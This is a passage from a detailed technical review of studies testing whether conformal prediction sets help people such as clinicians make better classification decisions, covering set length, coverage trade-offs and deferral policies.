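One example from the trial is the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you". Its prediction set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The official answer is optimism, but a careful reader could easily choose approval. Raising the coverage would not prevent such a mistake, and the longer sets might cause more of them.

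### Longer sets and a weaker model

The researchers then recruited another 150 people for follow-up runs. In one, they changed the temperature scaling on the emotion task so that the sets averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, with the same target coverage. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the original sets and 55.4% for top-3 lists. People were about equally accurate in both versions on sets of the same length, but the version with longer sets produced fewer singletons, on which people were most accurate.

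The drop of 2.2 points is only weak evidence, since its standard error is about 1.8 points. The people with longer sets also joined after the main trial, so people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. Still, the result fits the rest of the trial. Both versions used the same model, score and α, so a clinic could lose much of the advantage over top-3 lists because of a technical setting that does not affect the coverage guarantee.

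In the other follow-up, the researchers replaced the model for the photographs with a weaker one that was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Its top-3 lists missed the right label in about 20% of the calibration cases, so the researchers built the conformal sets to have the same miss rate. Compared with the weaker model, the stronger one raised coverage by a similar amount for lists and sets, but people's accuracy rose much more with sets.

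A better model makes a top-3 list more likely to contain the right label, but the person still has to choose among three. With conformal sets, a better model produces more singletons, so the person more often has only one label to consider. The advantage of sets over top-3 lists may therefore grow as classifiers improve. The models in the trial used network designs from 2019 to 2021, and a stronger model would probably produce more singletons on the same tasks.

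A stronger model would also make three labels a poor choice for the fixed list. On the names task, the model's first choice was already right 91.1% of the time, so a list of two might have been a stronger baseline. The trial used three labels for every task, so it doesn't show how conformal sets would compare with shorter lists.

### Shorter lists or a signal of doubt?

The conformal sets were shorter on average than the top-3 lists, and their length showed how unsure the model was. Either difference could explain why people did better with them, and Cresswell and colleagues credit both.

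Breaking the results down by set length does not show whether sets help by removing wrong labels or by showing how confident the model is. People with sets had their largest advantage over the other groups when the set was a singleton, which does both. The follow-up with longer sets also changed both factors at once.

A fourth group could help separate the two explanations. This group would see the top-3 list with a note of whether the conformal set for that case had one, two, or more labels, so they would know how uncertain the prediction was but still have three labels to choose from. The uncertainty signal would explain the advantage of conformal sets if this group did as well as people given those sets, and the shorter lists would explain it if the group did no better than people given plain top-3 lists.

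A clinic choosing between top-3 lists and ordinary conformal sets does not need to know whether people benefit from short lists or from the signal that list length gives, because the sets provide both. The question matters for someone choosing the RAPS penalty. A heavy penalty evens out the lengths and so weakens the signal, which is harmless if people benefit only from short lists but a mistake if they benefit from the signal.

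People in the unaided group, who never saw a set, were less accurate and slower on the cases for which the model produced large sets. Many of the same cases were therefore hard for both people and the model. When this happens, a large set adds little to what people would notice about difficulty themselves, though it could still lead them to slow down.

### Where the model did better alone

People with conformal sets were less accurate than the model alone on both text tasks, out of three tasks in total. The gap was 8.1 percentage points for identifying emotions in comments. The simplest deferral policy, letting the model decide every case, would therefore have been more accurate than the sets on both text tasks. The trial had no group that worked with a deferral system, so it cannot show how sets compare with a good one.

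Part of the gap may arise because participants did not know which label the model considered most probable, unless the set contained only one. Always choosing that label gives the model's accuracy of 67.2%. Picking at random from the top-3 lists for emotions would have been right 31.5% of the time, so the 55.4% that people achieved reflects a good deal of their own judgment. Showing the ranking might have helped them more, but it might also have led them to copy the model's mistakes.

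The photograph task was the only one on which people and the model together did better than either alone. Unaided people were already more accurate than the model, and conformal sets improved their accuracy further. This happened even though participants saw each picture for less than a quarter of a second, while the model could use every pixel.

The gain on the photographs was uneven. The model was bad at recognizing bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with its sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without aid. The model was better than people on others, such as backpacks and candles, and people with its sets sometimes did better than either alone. A clinic whose model is weak on one diagnosis could see the same pattern, with higher average accuracy but more mistakes on that diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024),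 by the same team, later tested whether sets widen gaps between groups.

The researchers also made each label equally common in the calibration and test cases. Moles and melanomas are not equally common in a clinic, and a model's errors matter more or less depending on how often the kinds of cases it handles poorly occur. Hullman and colleagues warn against taking any single experiment as proof that a coverage level or algorithm works best for people in general.

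### Few tests with professionals

The 450 participants only had to be fluent in English, and about two thirds of everyone in the trial and its follow-ups were in their twenties. Unlike them, a dermatologist has years of training and access to information that the model lacks. Sets could be less useful to dermatologists, because they have less to learn from the model, or more useful, because they are better at choosing between two similar diagnoses.

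Studies in which professionals use prediction sets are scarce. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 62 cardiologists interpreted electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each recording, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The study used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which researchers control the output of what looks to participants like a working AI system.

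Cardiologists who were shown prediction sets were significantly more accurate. The effect was d = 0.53 on complex cases and d = 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation relevant to the case raised accuracy further (d = 0.62).

This result is encouraging for sets, and it comes from the kind of user they are meant for, but the estimates are imprecise. If the two groups were about equal in size and each cardiologist counts as one observation, the true effect behind the estimate of 0.53 could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1. The study also made a different comparison from the trial with 450 people, testing sets against a single suggestion. A set will usually contain the right diagnosis more often than a single suggestion does, so the cardiologists may have benefited simply from seeing alternatives, and a top-3 list might have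 helped them just as much. Because the researchers controlled what was displayed, the benefit in practice depends on how closely a working model's sets resemble the ones they showed.

Doctors may also want prediction sets for purposes other than picking one label. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews from 2022 in which clinicians gave two uses for the sets: ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and identifying patients who might have a serious condition and should stay in hospital. In the first use, a set that omits the patient's actual condition could do great harm. Neither use requires the doctor to name the correct diagnosis, so an experiment that scores only whether people pick the correct label could miss much of the benefit and harm of prediction sets.

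*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with doctors' judgments but did not ask doctors to use the sets. Several experts had labeled images of cervical tissue for signs of abnormal cells, sometimes disagreeing. The conformal set exactly matched the set of labels experts had given an image only about a third of the time, and no combination of three networks, three scores and four values of α raised this above 37%. An exact match is a strict test, and standard conformal sets are designed to contain one true label, not every label an expert might choose. Still, the result suggests that a doctor should not read a two-label set as the two diagnoses on which colleagues would split.

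New data on people are so rare that *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), which develops a method for deciding when to show someone information, still uses answers from the 2,751-person study of 2023. This is partly because participants can be hard to recruit. Hullman would have preferred a medical task for her lab's experiment, but found that "it's hard to get access to physicians". A related registered trial with clinicians, UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, compares AI predictions with and without a 95% interval around a probability, including some predictions that are deliberately misleading, but it uses no prediction sets.

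A full trial with doctors would need about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5, or 192 for the three groups that Cresswell and colleagues compared. A trial that large is feasible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians for their experiment on deferral. A clinic could use fewer doctors by having each dermatologist assess three batches of lesions in random order, one without aid, one with top-3 lists and one with conformal sets. This would remove differences in skill between groups, and a fourth batch could test deferral on the same doctors.

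## How set length affects accuracy and effort

In the main trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the conformal sets averaged between 1.68 and 2.49 labels, and no task had more than 20 possible answers. Dermatologists distinguish hundreds of skin conditions, and a classifier with that many labels can produce long sets. These take more time to read, and a hurried reader may overlook the right label.

### A test with 1,000 possible labels

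Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested sets on a task of this kind. They recruited 600 people online and asked each to label 16 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They divided the participants equally among four displays:

- no aid
- the model's most probable label with its probability ("top-1")
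- the ten most probable labels with their probabilities ("top-10")
- a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%, built with the RAPS score, which penalizes labels far down the ranking

The sets listed the most probable labels first but showed no probabilities. Participants could search the whole catalogue and choose any label, so this was lenient use. They earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

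The researchers chose 80 photographs and degraded half of them with heavy blur, snow or frost, which the calibration images did not have. The normal and degraded halves were each split evenly between easy and hard images, and between images with relatively short and relatively long sets, with ten images for each combination. An image counted as easy if the model gave the right label a probability of at least about 49%. Each participant labelled 4 normal and 12 degraded photographs.

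| | Normal images | Degraded images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 53% | 38% | 41% |
| Top-1 label | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| Top-10 list | 76% | 59% | 64% |
| Conformal set | 73% | 63% | 66% |
| Model alone | 73% | 52% | 57% |

Any aid raised accuracy by more than 20 points, while the choice of aid changed it by only 3. People with prediction sets had the highest overall accuracy, but only because three in four of the images were degraded. On normal images, they were slightly less accurate than people with either of the other aids. If normal and degraded images had been equally common, people with sets would have been about half a point more accurate than people with top-10 lists.

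### Short and long sets

The sets averaged 8.0 labels for one half of the hard normal images and 51.5 for the other. (The paper's discussion of this result gives 2.6 and 19.5, which are the figures for the easy images.) When the sets were short, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% for people with top-10 lists and 55.6% for people with the top-1 label. When the sets were long, people with sets were right only 52.8% of the time. The sets contained the right label for nine in ten images in both halves, so missing labels do not explain the drop.

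Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading long sets overloaded people, but part of the 21-point drop probably comes from harder photographs. Nobody saw the same photograph with both a short and a long set, and the photographs with long sets were also harder for people who had no aid. Their answers were typically 3.83 steps from the right one in a tree of categories, compared with 2.44 for photographs with short sets.

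With only ten images in each group, a few unusual images could also shift the result. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between images, so its margins of error are too narrow for predicting results with new images. Comparing aids on the same images is more reliable than comparing short sets with long ones, which come from different images.

The model's top label was right for all 20 easy degraded images, so every aid included the right answer. People were right 89.6% of the time with the top-1 label, 85.7% with top-10 lists and 79.5% with sets. Set length alone cannot explain the lower accuracy with sets, because half of these images had sets averaging only five labels, and people did about equally well on both halves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities in the top-10 lists helped people find the right label. Someone who sees a set without probabilities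 cannot tell whether its first label has a probability of 90% or 20%.

Sets performed best on the hard degraded images, with an important exception. The table shows how often each aid contained the right label and how often people were right.

| | Shorter sets (average 30 labels): right label shown | People right | Longer sets (average 91 labels): right label shown | People right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
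| No aid | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top-1 label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top-10 list | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

On images with shorter sets, people were most accurate with the sets, which contained the right label much more often than the top-10 lists did. On images with longer sets, the top-10 lists usually omitted the right label and lowered accuracy by 22 points. For these images, people were far more accurate with the sets than with the lists, but no more accurate than with no aid, even though they had to look through about 91 labels.

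Unaided people did much better on the images with the longest sets than on the other hard degraded images, so the images that were hardest for the model were not the hardest for people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it might be better to withhold predictions in such cases. They also suggest that very long sets may guide people towards labels close to the right one, because answers were 4.2 steps away with the 30-label sets and 3.4 steps away with the 91-label sets. But unaided people's answers were also closer on the images with the longer sets, at less than 3.7 steps away compared with 5.67, so the images are a likelier explanation.

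### Overlooked labels, time and perceived value

People often chose a wrong label even when the right one was in the set or list. In discussing the normal images, Zhang and colleagues report that this accounted for 60% of the wrong answers with sets and 80% of those with top-10 lists. Their other figures imply higher shares. The sets omitted the right label for 2 of the 40 normal images, or 5%, while people with sets were wrong 27% of the time. Even if every omission led to an error, the set contained the right label in at least 22 of every 27 errors, or about 81%. The same calculation for top-10 lists gives about 90%. Higher coverage could therefore have prevented few of these mistakes, as on the emotion task in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

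Although people could answer outside the set, many never did. For normal images, 90% of people with sets always answered from the set, and 48% did so for degraded images. Only 39% of people with a top-1 label accepted it for every normal image. A long set can therefore work much like strict use, where people must answer from the set, because they search within it instead of looking elsewhere.

Participants took about 20 minutes on average, or roughly 75 seconds per photograph. Those with top-10 lists or prediction sets took slightly longer than the others. A designer would need separate times for short and long sets to estimate workload, but Zhang and colleagues do not give them.

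At the end, participants said how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to have the same aid for another 16 images. The average was $1.84 for top-10 lists, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for the top-1 label. These differences are well within the margin of error. The sets raised the average bonus by $0.98, compared with $0.88 for the lists and $0.86 for the single label, so people valued every aid at roughly twice what it earned them. A clinic that asks its dermatologists which display they prefer may therefore learn little about which one helps them most.

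### Why the three-task trial was more favorable

The number of labels probably accounts for much of the difference between these results and those of Cresswell and colleagues. Participants in the Cresswell trial could see all 10 or 20 possible answers on one screen, and the sets usually narrowed them to one, two or three. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the sets for normal images averaged about 20 labels, as many as there were possible answers in the Cresswell trial's largest task.

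The two studies also compared prediction sets with different kinds of lists. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's probabilities and ranking from everyone, so the sets and the lists gave the same kind of information. Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities with the top-1 label and the top-10 list but not with the sets, although a designer could easily add them. A group that saw sets with probabilities would have shown how much of the sets' disadvantage on easy images came from leaving the probabilities out.

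Cresswell and colleagues also tested people on unselected cases, while Zhang and colleagues chose images to balance difficulty and set length. For normal images, this selection probably made sets look worse than they would in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues drew from 25,000 normal images, of which 56% had sets with one label and only 17% had sets with more than 15. In the experiment, half of the normal images came from groups whose sets averaged 19.5 and 51.5 labels.

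The selection of degraded images favored sets. Across all images with the five kinds of damage, the sets contained the right label about 80% of the time and the top-10 lists about 70%. For the images that people saw, the figures were 95% and 70%. This wider gap in coverage, 25 points instead of 10, could account for some or all of the sets' 4-point advantage in accuracy. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, wrote that the results are most informative when a designer expects sets to maintain their coverage better than lists as conditions change. She doubted that designers could often know this in advance.

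### How much time do long sets take?

The longest prediction sets deserve separate attention, as a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose a dermatologist handles 1,000 cases with sets of three different lengths. Even a set with one label takes a few seconds, because the dermatologist still looks at the photograph before accepting the label.

| Labels in the set | Cases | Time per case | Total time | Share of time |
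|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 5 seconds | 3,500 seconds | 28% |
| 3 | 200 | 15 seconds | 3,000 seconds | 24% |
| 20 | 100 | 60 seconds | 6,000 seconds | 48% |

The work takes 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The average set has only 3.3 labels, but the longest tenth of the sets takes almost half the time.

The average can also mislead a designer choosing between improvements. Turning 100 of the three-label sets into singletons would lower the average by 0.2 labels and save 1,000 seconds. Shortening all the 20-label sets to 18 labels would lower the average by the same amount but save only about 530 seconds, if each label beyond the third takes about 2.6 seconds to read.

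Two systems with the same average set length can take different amounts of time. Suppose 700 sets have three labels and 300 have four, which again averages 3.3. At the same reading speeds, the work takes about 15,800 seconds, 26% longer than before, because there are no single-label sets, which are quick to read. A designer comparing only average lengths would miss this difference, and choosing the system with the smaller maximum length would mean choosing the slower one.

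A better estimate multiplies the number of sets of each length by the time such sets take, then adds the products. A clinic can get the counts by running the model on past photographs. To get the times, it has to time its own dermatologists on sets of various lengths, including long ones, and it should also time them without any aid. If an unaided diagnosis takes 40 seconds, a 20-label set makes the dermatologist 20 seconds slower, and the clinic might do better to defer those cases.

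The trial should record both speed and accuracy, because a dermatologist can get through a 20-label set quickly by choosing the first plausible diagnosis, which may be wrong. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, which simulates users identifying plants, notes that its accuracy figures leave out effort, an aspect of decision-making. Its "expert verifier" never overlooks the right label, so it would be as accurate with a set of 500 species as with a set of five, but few real botanists would read a list of 500 to the end.

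### Shortening sets, and what it costs

A better model is the most attractive way to get shorter sets because it does not require lower coverage. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that more accurate language models produced smaller sets at the same coverage on questions from subjects including medicine and chemistry. The effect was large in the plant disease study *MRC-Net* (2026), whose sets had close to 90% coverage on three collections of photographs. On two of them, the sets averaged close to one label and more than 94% were singletons. On the third, which had photographs taken in natural settings, the model's top label was right only 39% of the time, and the sets averaged 2.68 labels, with 29% singletons.

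Improving a model usually takes more labelled data, which calibration also needs. Zhang and colleagues found only fairly small advantages for prediction sets. Like Mehrtens and colleagues, they note that the images used for calibration might sometimes be more useful for training.

The choice of nonconformity score can also shorten sets without changing the model. *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* (2026) found that average set size varied substantially with the score and the number of labels. A poor choice can make sets useless. In *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* (2026), a model sorted scans into four classes by how much the spinal canal had narrowed. With a conformal version of top-k lists and a 95% target, the sets contained all four classes, so coverage was 100% but the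 sets ruled nothing out. If a method gives every case the same number of labels and three labels fall slightly short of the target, every case gets all four.

Regularized scores such as RAPS penalize long sets but do not cap their length. Hullman reports that some participants in the ImageNet study saw sets of more than 100 labels, even though the researchers had chosen RAPS to keep sets small. A stronger penalty would have shortened them, with the drawback of making set lengths more uniform.

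Lowering the coverage target always shortens sets or leaves them unchanged. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* (2026), a study of patients with advanced lung cancer, used a target of 80% to keep sets short. The model predicted whether a patient would respond to treatment, so a set with both labels ruled nothing out. The researchers expected many more patients to get such sets at 90% or 95% coverage. By choosing 80%, they accepted that the set could omit the correct label for one patient in five.

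The patients who lose coverage are often the ones who are hard to diagnose. In the lesion example, sets built with the plain score include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.17. Raising this cut-off to 0.20 removes basal cell carcinoma from the set for lesion C and leaves the sets for A and B unchanged. If eight in ten lesions are like A and one each like B and C, overall coverage falls only from 90.6% to 88.8%, but coverage for lesions like C falls from 91% to 73%.

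Coverage can fall even further for rare labels. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* tested sets on photographs of 1,081 plant species, some common and many rare. With the plain score and a target of 90%, sets averaged 1.57 species, but 421 species had coverage below 50%. Giving every species its own threshold raised coverage above 50% for all of them, but the sets then averaged 780 species, which would be too many to help a botanist.

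A compromise is to divide the model's probability for each label by how common that label is. Suppose 60% of a clinic's lesions are moles and 5% are melanomas. If the model gives a lesion a 48% probability of being a mole and a 10% probability of being a melanoma, the mole's ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 and the melanoma's is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. Melanoma enters the set first because the photograph doubled its probability and lowered the mole's. On the plant photographs, this score kept the overall coverage guarantee with sets averaging 2.57 labels, and the number of species with coverage below 50% fell from 421 to 180.

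Another option is to use a weighted average of each species' own threshold and the general one. Giving the species' own threshold 99% of the weight reduces the average set from 780 species to 7.6. With a target of 90%, this method guarantees only 80% overall coverage, though the measured coverage was close to 90%.

### Making a long list easier to search

A designer can also make a set easier to read without removing any labels, most simply by listing the most probable labels first. If a set has ten labels, and the first is right 60% of the time while the other nine are equally likely, the right label's average position is 3. In a random order, it would be 5.5.

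However, sorting the list by probability helps least when the model has no clear favorite. For lesion C, the four listed diagnoses have probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.18. When the right diagnosis is among them, its average position is 2.3 in the sorted list and 2.5 in a random one. Sorting therefore hardly shortens the search, but it may still encourage the dermatologist to favor the first diagnosis.

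The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that sorting the labels is not enough to ensure that people pick the right one, even when the model ranks it first. Their sets were sorted, and the first label was right for every easy degraded image, yet people with sets chose it or found it by searching only 79.5% of the time. Showing probabilities alongside the labels might have helped, but it could also lead people to accept wrong labels that the model rates as highly probable.

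Grouping similar labels may help when a long set contains many variations on one answer. Twenty breeds of dog are easier to search under one heading than scattered among vehicles and furniture. The set for lesion C could have two headings, one for harmless growths (mole and seborrhoeic keratosis) and one for cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma). A dermatologist who only has to decide whether to take a biopsy may not need to choose between the two cancers.

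Zhang and colleagues gave participants a tree of categories to search for related labels, but did not group the labels within the prediction sets. About 60% of participants shown a top-1 label appeared to use the tree to find a better match, compared with 28% of those shown prediction sets and 23% of those shown top-10 lists. People with many suggestions may feel less need to look further, so designers should group the labels in the set itself rather than put the groups behind an extra click.

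### Fixing the length and letting coverage vary

If doctors will read only five diagnoses, a clinic can cut every set after the fifth label. In the invented workload, this would reduce the reading time for each 20-label set from 60 seconds to about 20. The dermatologist would save 4,000 seconds, or 32% of the total.

To measure how much coverage is lost by cutting long sets, the clinic can take past cases with confirmed diagnoses and count how often the cut removes the correct one. Suppose the hardest tenth of cases have long sets, and the cut removes the correct diagnosis in 30 out of 100 of them. Coverage then falls by only 3 points overall, but by 30 points for the cases with long sets, which are also the only cases where the cut saves effort.

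Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, propose a more formal method that starts with a limit on length and calculates a coverage level for each case. It uses e-values in place of ranks, so that α can depend on the case. The steps are:

1. Give every possible label a score, such as minus the logarithm of its probability.
2. Divide each label's score by the average of the calibration scores and that label's own score. The result is its e-value.
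3. Find the smallest α for which no more labels than the limit have an e-value below 1/α.
4. Show those labels and report 1 − α as the coverage level for the case.

The e-value guarantee is weaker than the standard one, but if α varies little, it implies that overall coverage is at least roughly 1 minus the average α.

Suppose the clinic allows three diagnoses per lesion and has a large calibration set, with the same mix of lesions as before. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average calibration score is about 0.58. For lesion C, basal cell carcinoma has a score of −log(0.18), or about 1.71, so its e-value is 1.71 / 0.58, or about 2.96. To exclude it, α must be at least 1 / 2.96, or about 0.34. The same calculation for the other lesions gives these results:

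| Lesion | Diagnoses listed | Reported coverage level | Chance that the list contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis | 87% | 98% |
| B | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis | 79% | 91% |
| C | Mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis | 66% | 73% |
| Average for this mix | | 84% | 95% |

All three lesions get an ordinary top-3 list. The method uses the smallest α that keeps the list within the limit, so it fills each list up to the limit even when one diagnosis would have been enough. This adds two unlikely diagnoses to lesion A's list, where a standard conformal set would have had only "mole". The reported level shows that lesion C is harder than lesion A, which a plain top-3 list does not. But a doctor could easily mistake that level for the probability that this particular list is right.

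The reported average of 84% is also far below the actual 95%. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be conservative. They tested the method on small photographs in ten categories, with limits of one, two and three labels and between 100 and 5,000 calibration images. Actual coverage was always higher than 1 minus the average α. They estimated that average by treating each calibration image in turn as new and averaging the resulting values of α. The estimate was more accurate with more calibration images.

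Gauthier and colleagues point out an easier way to estimate coverage when the limit is constant. If the cases are independent draws from one population, the clinic can count how often the top three diagnoses include the right one in its calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 95%, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. The same method works if the limit varies by a rule that the clinic fixed beforehand and that uses only the photograph, such as five diagnoses for unusual lesions and three for the rest.

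E-values are more useful when nobody can fix the rule in advance. A doctor might look at a set and ask for a shorter one, or the limit on set length might depend on the calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* gives the example of doctors who have time to consider only three or four diagnoses. It also tests limits of three and five labels on handwritten characters with 62 possible labels. In one case, a limit of five gave a coverage level of 93%, which a user could weigh before deciding whether to rely on the list.

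The neural network in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* replaces the strict limit with a trade-off between size and coverage. It chooses α for each case so as to minimize, on average,

number of labels + λ × α,

where λ is the penalty for accepting a higher miss rate. Suppose a 99% set has seven diagnoses and a 98% set has three. The shorter set saves four labels but raises α by 0.01, so the network should prefer it if λ is below 400. With a higher λ, the network should keep the longer set.

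A designer can choose λ so that the expected set size meets a target, such as three labels. Hard cases can still have longer sets, which avoids the worst effects of cutting every list to the same length. But the target applies only to the average, so a clinic using this method still has to check how many sets are very long.

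## Combining sets with deferral

A clinic does not have to treat every lesion the same way. It can show sets for some, defer others, and let the model answer the rest. To decide where a set is worth showing, the clinic needs to compare it with deferral on the cases in question. Under strict use, a set leads to more right answers than plain deferral in a group of cases when

coverage in the group × accuracy when the set contains the true label > unaided accuracy in the group.

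All three figures must come from the same group, because overall coverage can be much higher than coverage on the cases that people decide. Suppose a system with 95% coverage handles 1,000 lesions, and 700 of its sets are singletons that are right 99% of the time. The sets contain the true diagnosis for 950 lesions, and 693 of those are singletons. The sets for the other 300 lesions, which people decide, therefore contain the true diagnosis in 257 cases, or 85.7%.

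The sets contain the right diagnosis for 85.7% of these 300 lesions. If the dermatologist picks the right diagnosis 85% of the time when it is in the set, their accuracy is 0.857 × 0.85, or 72.8%. If they would be right 70% of the time unaided, the sets add only about 28 right diagnoses per 1,000 lesions. The dermatologist has to be right on at least 81.7% of the covered cases for the sets to improve on that unaided accuracy.

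When overall coverage is fixed, more accurate singletons mean lower coverage for the remaining sets. Those sets would have 90.3% coverage if the singletons were right 97% of the time, and 83.3% if the singletons were always right. A clinic that is told "95% coverage" and "99% accurate singletons" should therefore expect its dermatologists to see sets that miss the diagnosis far more often than one time in twenty.

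The comparison can also come out differently within the 300 lesions. Here is one way they might divide:

| Sets | Lesions | Coverage | Accuracy when the set contains the truth | Accuracy with the set | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 labels | 200 | 90% | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 labels | 100 | 77% | 74% | 57% | 60% |

Showing every set gives 219 correct diagnoses, and deferring all 300 lesions gives 210. Showing the short sets and deferring the lesions with long ones gives 222, and it also saves the dermatologist from reading the long sets. But reliably detecting a gap as small as 57% versus 60% would take about 4,000 answers with sets and as many without, so most clinics could justify a policy only for groups with much larger differences.

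### Deferring first, then building sets

Babbar and colleagues considered deferring the cases with the longest sets and rejected the idea, because a long set does not imply that the expert will do well on the case. Removing cases after calibration also voids the coverage guarantee for those that remain. Their alternative, D-CP, decides which cases to defer before it builds any sets:

1. Train a classifier together with a deferral policy, which marks each case as "defer" or "keep".
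2. Remove from the calibration set every case that the policy would defer.
3. Compute the conformal threshold from the remaining cases.
4. Send each new case to the expert unaided if the policy defers it, and otherwise show a prediction set.

The usual guarantee then applies to the kept cases, with n equal to the number of kept calibration cases. The policy depends only on the case itself and was fixed before calibration, so the kept calibration cases and a new kept case are still exchangeable. However, coverage is less predictable with fewer calibration cases. A clinic that defers 20% of its cases needs 1,250 calibration cases to keep 1,000, which is 25% more than it would need without deferral.

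For the policy, Babbar and colleagues adapted the training procedure of Mozannar and Sontag. The network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer", and it defers when the extra output is the largest. In the version they used, the loss on a training case is

−log(probability of the true label) − β × log(probability of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the expert labelled that case correctly. A larger β makes deferral more common. For kept cases, the method rescales the label probabilities to add up to 1 without the "defer" output.

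They prove that, under two conditions, the sets for kept cases contain fewer wrong labels, on average, than sets built for all cases. First, the score must depend only on the label's probability and rank labels in order of that probability, which is true of the plain score but not of APS or RAPS. Second, the model's average loss must be no higher on the kept cases than on all cases. If the expert is good only at easy lesions, a policy could violate this second condition by deferring the easy lesions and keeping the hard ones.

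Even when both conditions hold, a smaller average set size does not mean that the remaining cases get smaller sets. Deferring every lesion like C would lower the clinic's average from 1.4 labels to 1.1 only because it removes the longest sets. Lesions like A and B would keep the same sets.

The proof also has a gap. It shows that the average probability of the true label is higher among kept cases, but this doesn't guarantee a higher cut-off for entering a set, as the proof assumes. The cut-off depends on the cases where the true label has the lowest probability. Suppose that among 100 calibration cases, the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 in 50 cases, 0.5 in 41 and 0.05 in nine. For 90% coverage, a label needs a probability of at least 0.5 to enter a set. Now suppose the policy defers 20 of the middle group. The average probability of the true label rises from 0.66 to 0.70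 and the average loss falls. However, the nine bad cases are now more than 10% of the 80 that remain, so the cut-off drops to 0.05 and the sets get larger. This could easily happen if the model is confidently wrong on those nine cases and the policy therefore doesn't defer them.

In experiments, the sets did get shorter. On the benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, with a target of 90%, the results for kept images were as follows:

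| Share deferred | Accuracy of the top label | Average RAPS set | Average APS set | Average set with the plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 3.75 | 4.61 | 3.26 |
| 5% | 68.4% | 3.22 | 4.16 | 2.48 |
| 10% | 69.9% | 2.81 | 4.05 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 73.0% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.07 |

The table doesn't separate the effect of a stricter cut-off from the effect of removing hard images. The researchers also trained a different network for each deferral rate. The expert was a simulation that labelled 70% of images correctly, close to the 69% that 20 people achieved in a small control study.

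### How people did with D-CP

Babbar and colleagues ran two studies with online participants. In the first, 30 people labelled 18 images, with one group shown the model's top label and the other a RAPS set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the group with sets trusted the model more (8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9) and rated its predictions as more useful. Users' opinions of a system can therefore be a poor guide to whether it improves their accuracy.

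The second study tested D-CP with 60 people in two groups, who labelled 15 images. One group saw an ordinary RAPS set for every image. The other group saw shorter D-CP sets for 12 images and, for the remaining three, a notice that the model was unsure and was deferring to avoid misleading them. For a picture of a cockroach, for example, the ordinary set listed cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard and otter, while the D-CP set listed only cockroach.

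| | D-CP | Ordinary sets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 images | 76% | 67% | 0.002 |
| Accuracy, 12 kept images | 88% | 81% | 0.058 |
| Usefulness, out of 10 | 7.9 | 6.3 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 0.006 |

The averages imply that people were right roughly a quarter of the time on the three deferred images, and at most about a tenth of the time when they saw ordinary sets instead. Those sets contained only wrong labels, and people chose from them 93% of the time, although they were free to answer outside the set. Deferral helps when the alternative is a set that leaves out the right label.

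But the researchers chose the images so that the ordinary set omitted the true label for all three deferred images. For all 12 kept images, both sets contained the true label and the D-CP set was shorter. Cresswell and colleagues criticized this kind of hand-picking because it breaks exchangeability with the calibration images. Participants read that the classifier was "90% sure" of each set, but the ordinary sets contained the true label for 80% of the images, and the D-CP sets contained it for all 12 of theirs.

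The selection also exaggerates the benefit of deferral, because none of the deferred cases in the study had a set containing the true label. At 90% coverage, sets omit the true label in one case in ten. If a policy deferred 20% of cases, then even if those included every such case, half of the deferred cases would have had a set containing the true label.

The groups were also small. With 30 people in each, the accuracy effect of d = 0.83 could plausibly range from about 0.3 to 1.4, and using only 15 images adds further uncertainty. The paper is inconsistent about the number of participants, with one caption giving 15 people per group and the abstract giving 120 participants. No group worked with deferral alone, so there is no way to tell from the study whether the sets on the 12 kept images added anything to a good deferral policy.

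### Letting the model decide the singletons

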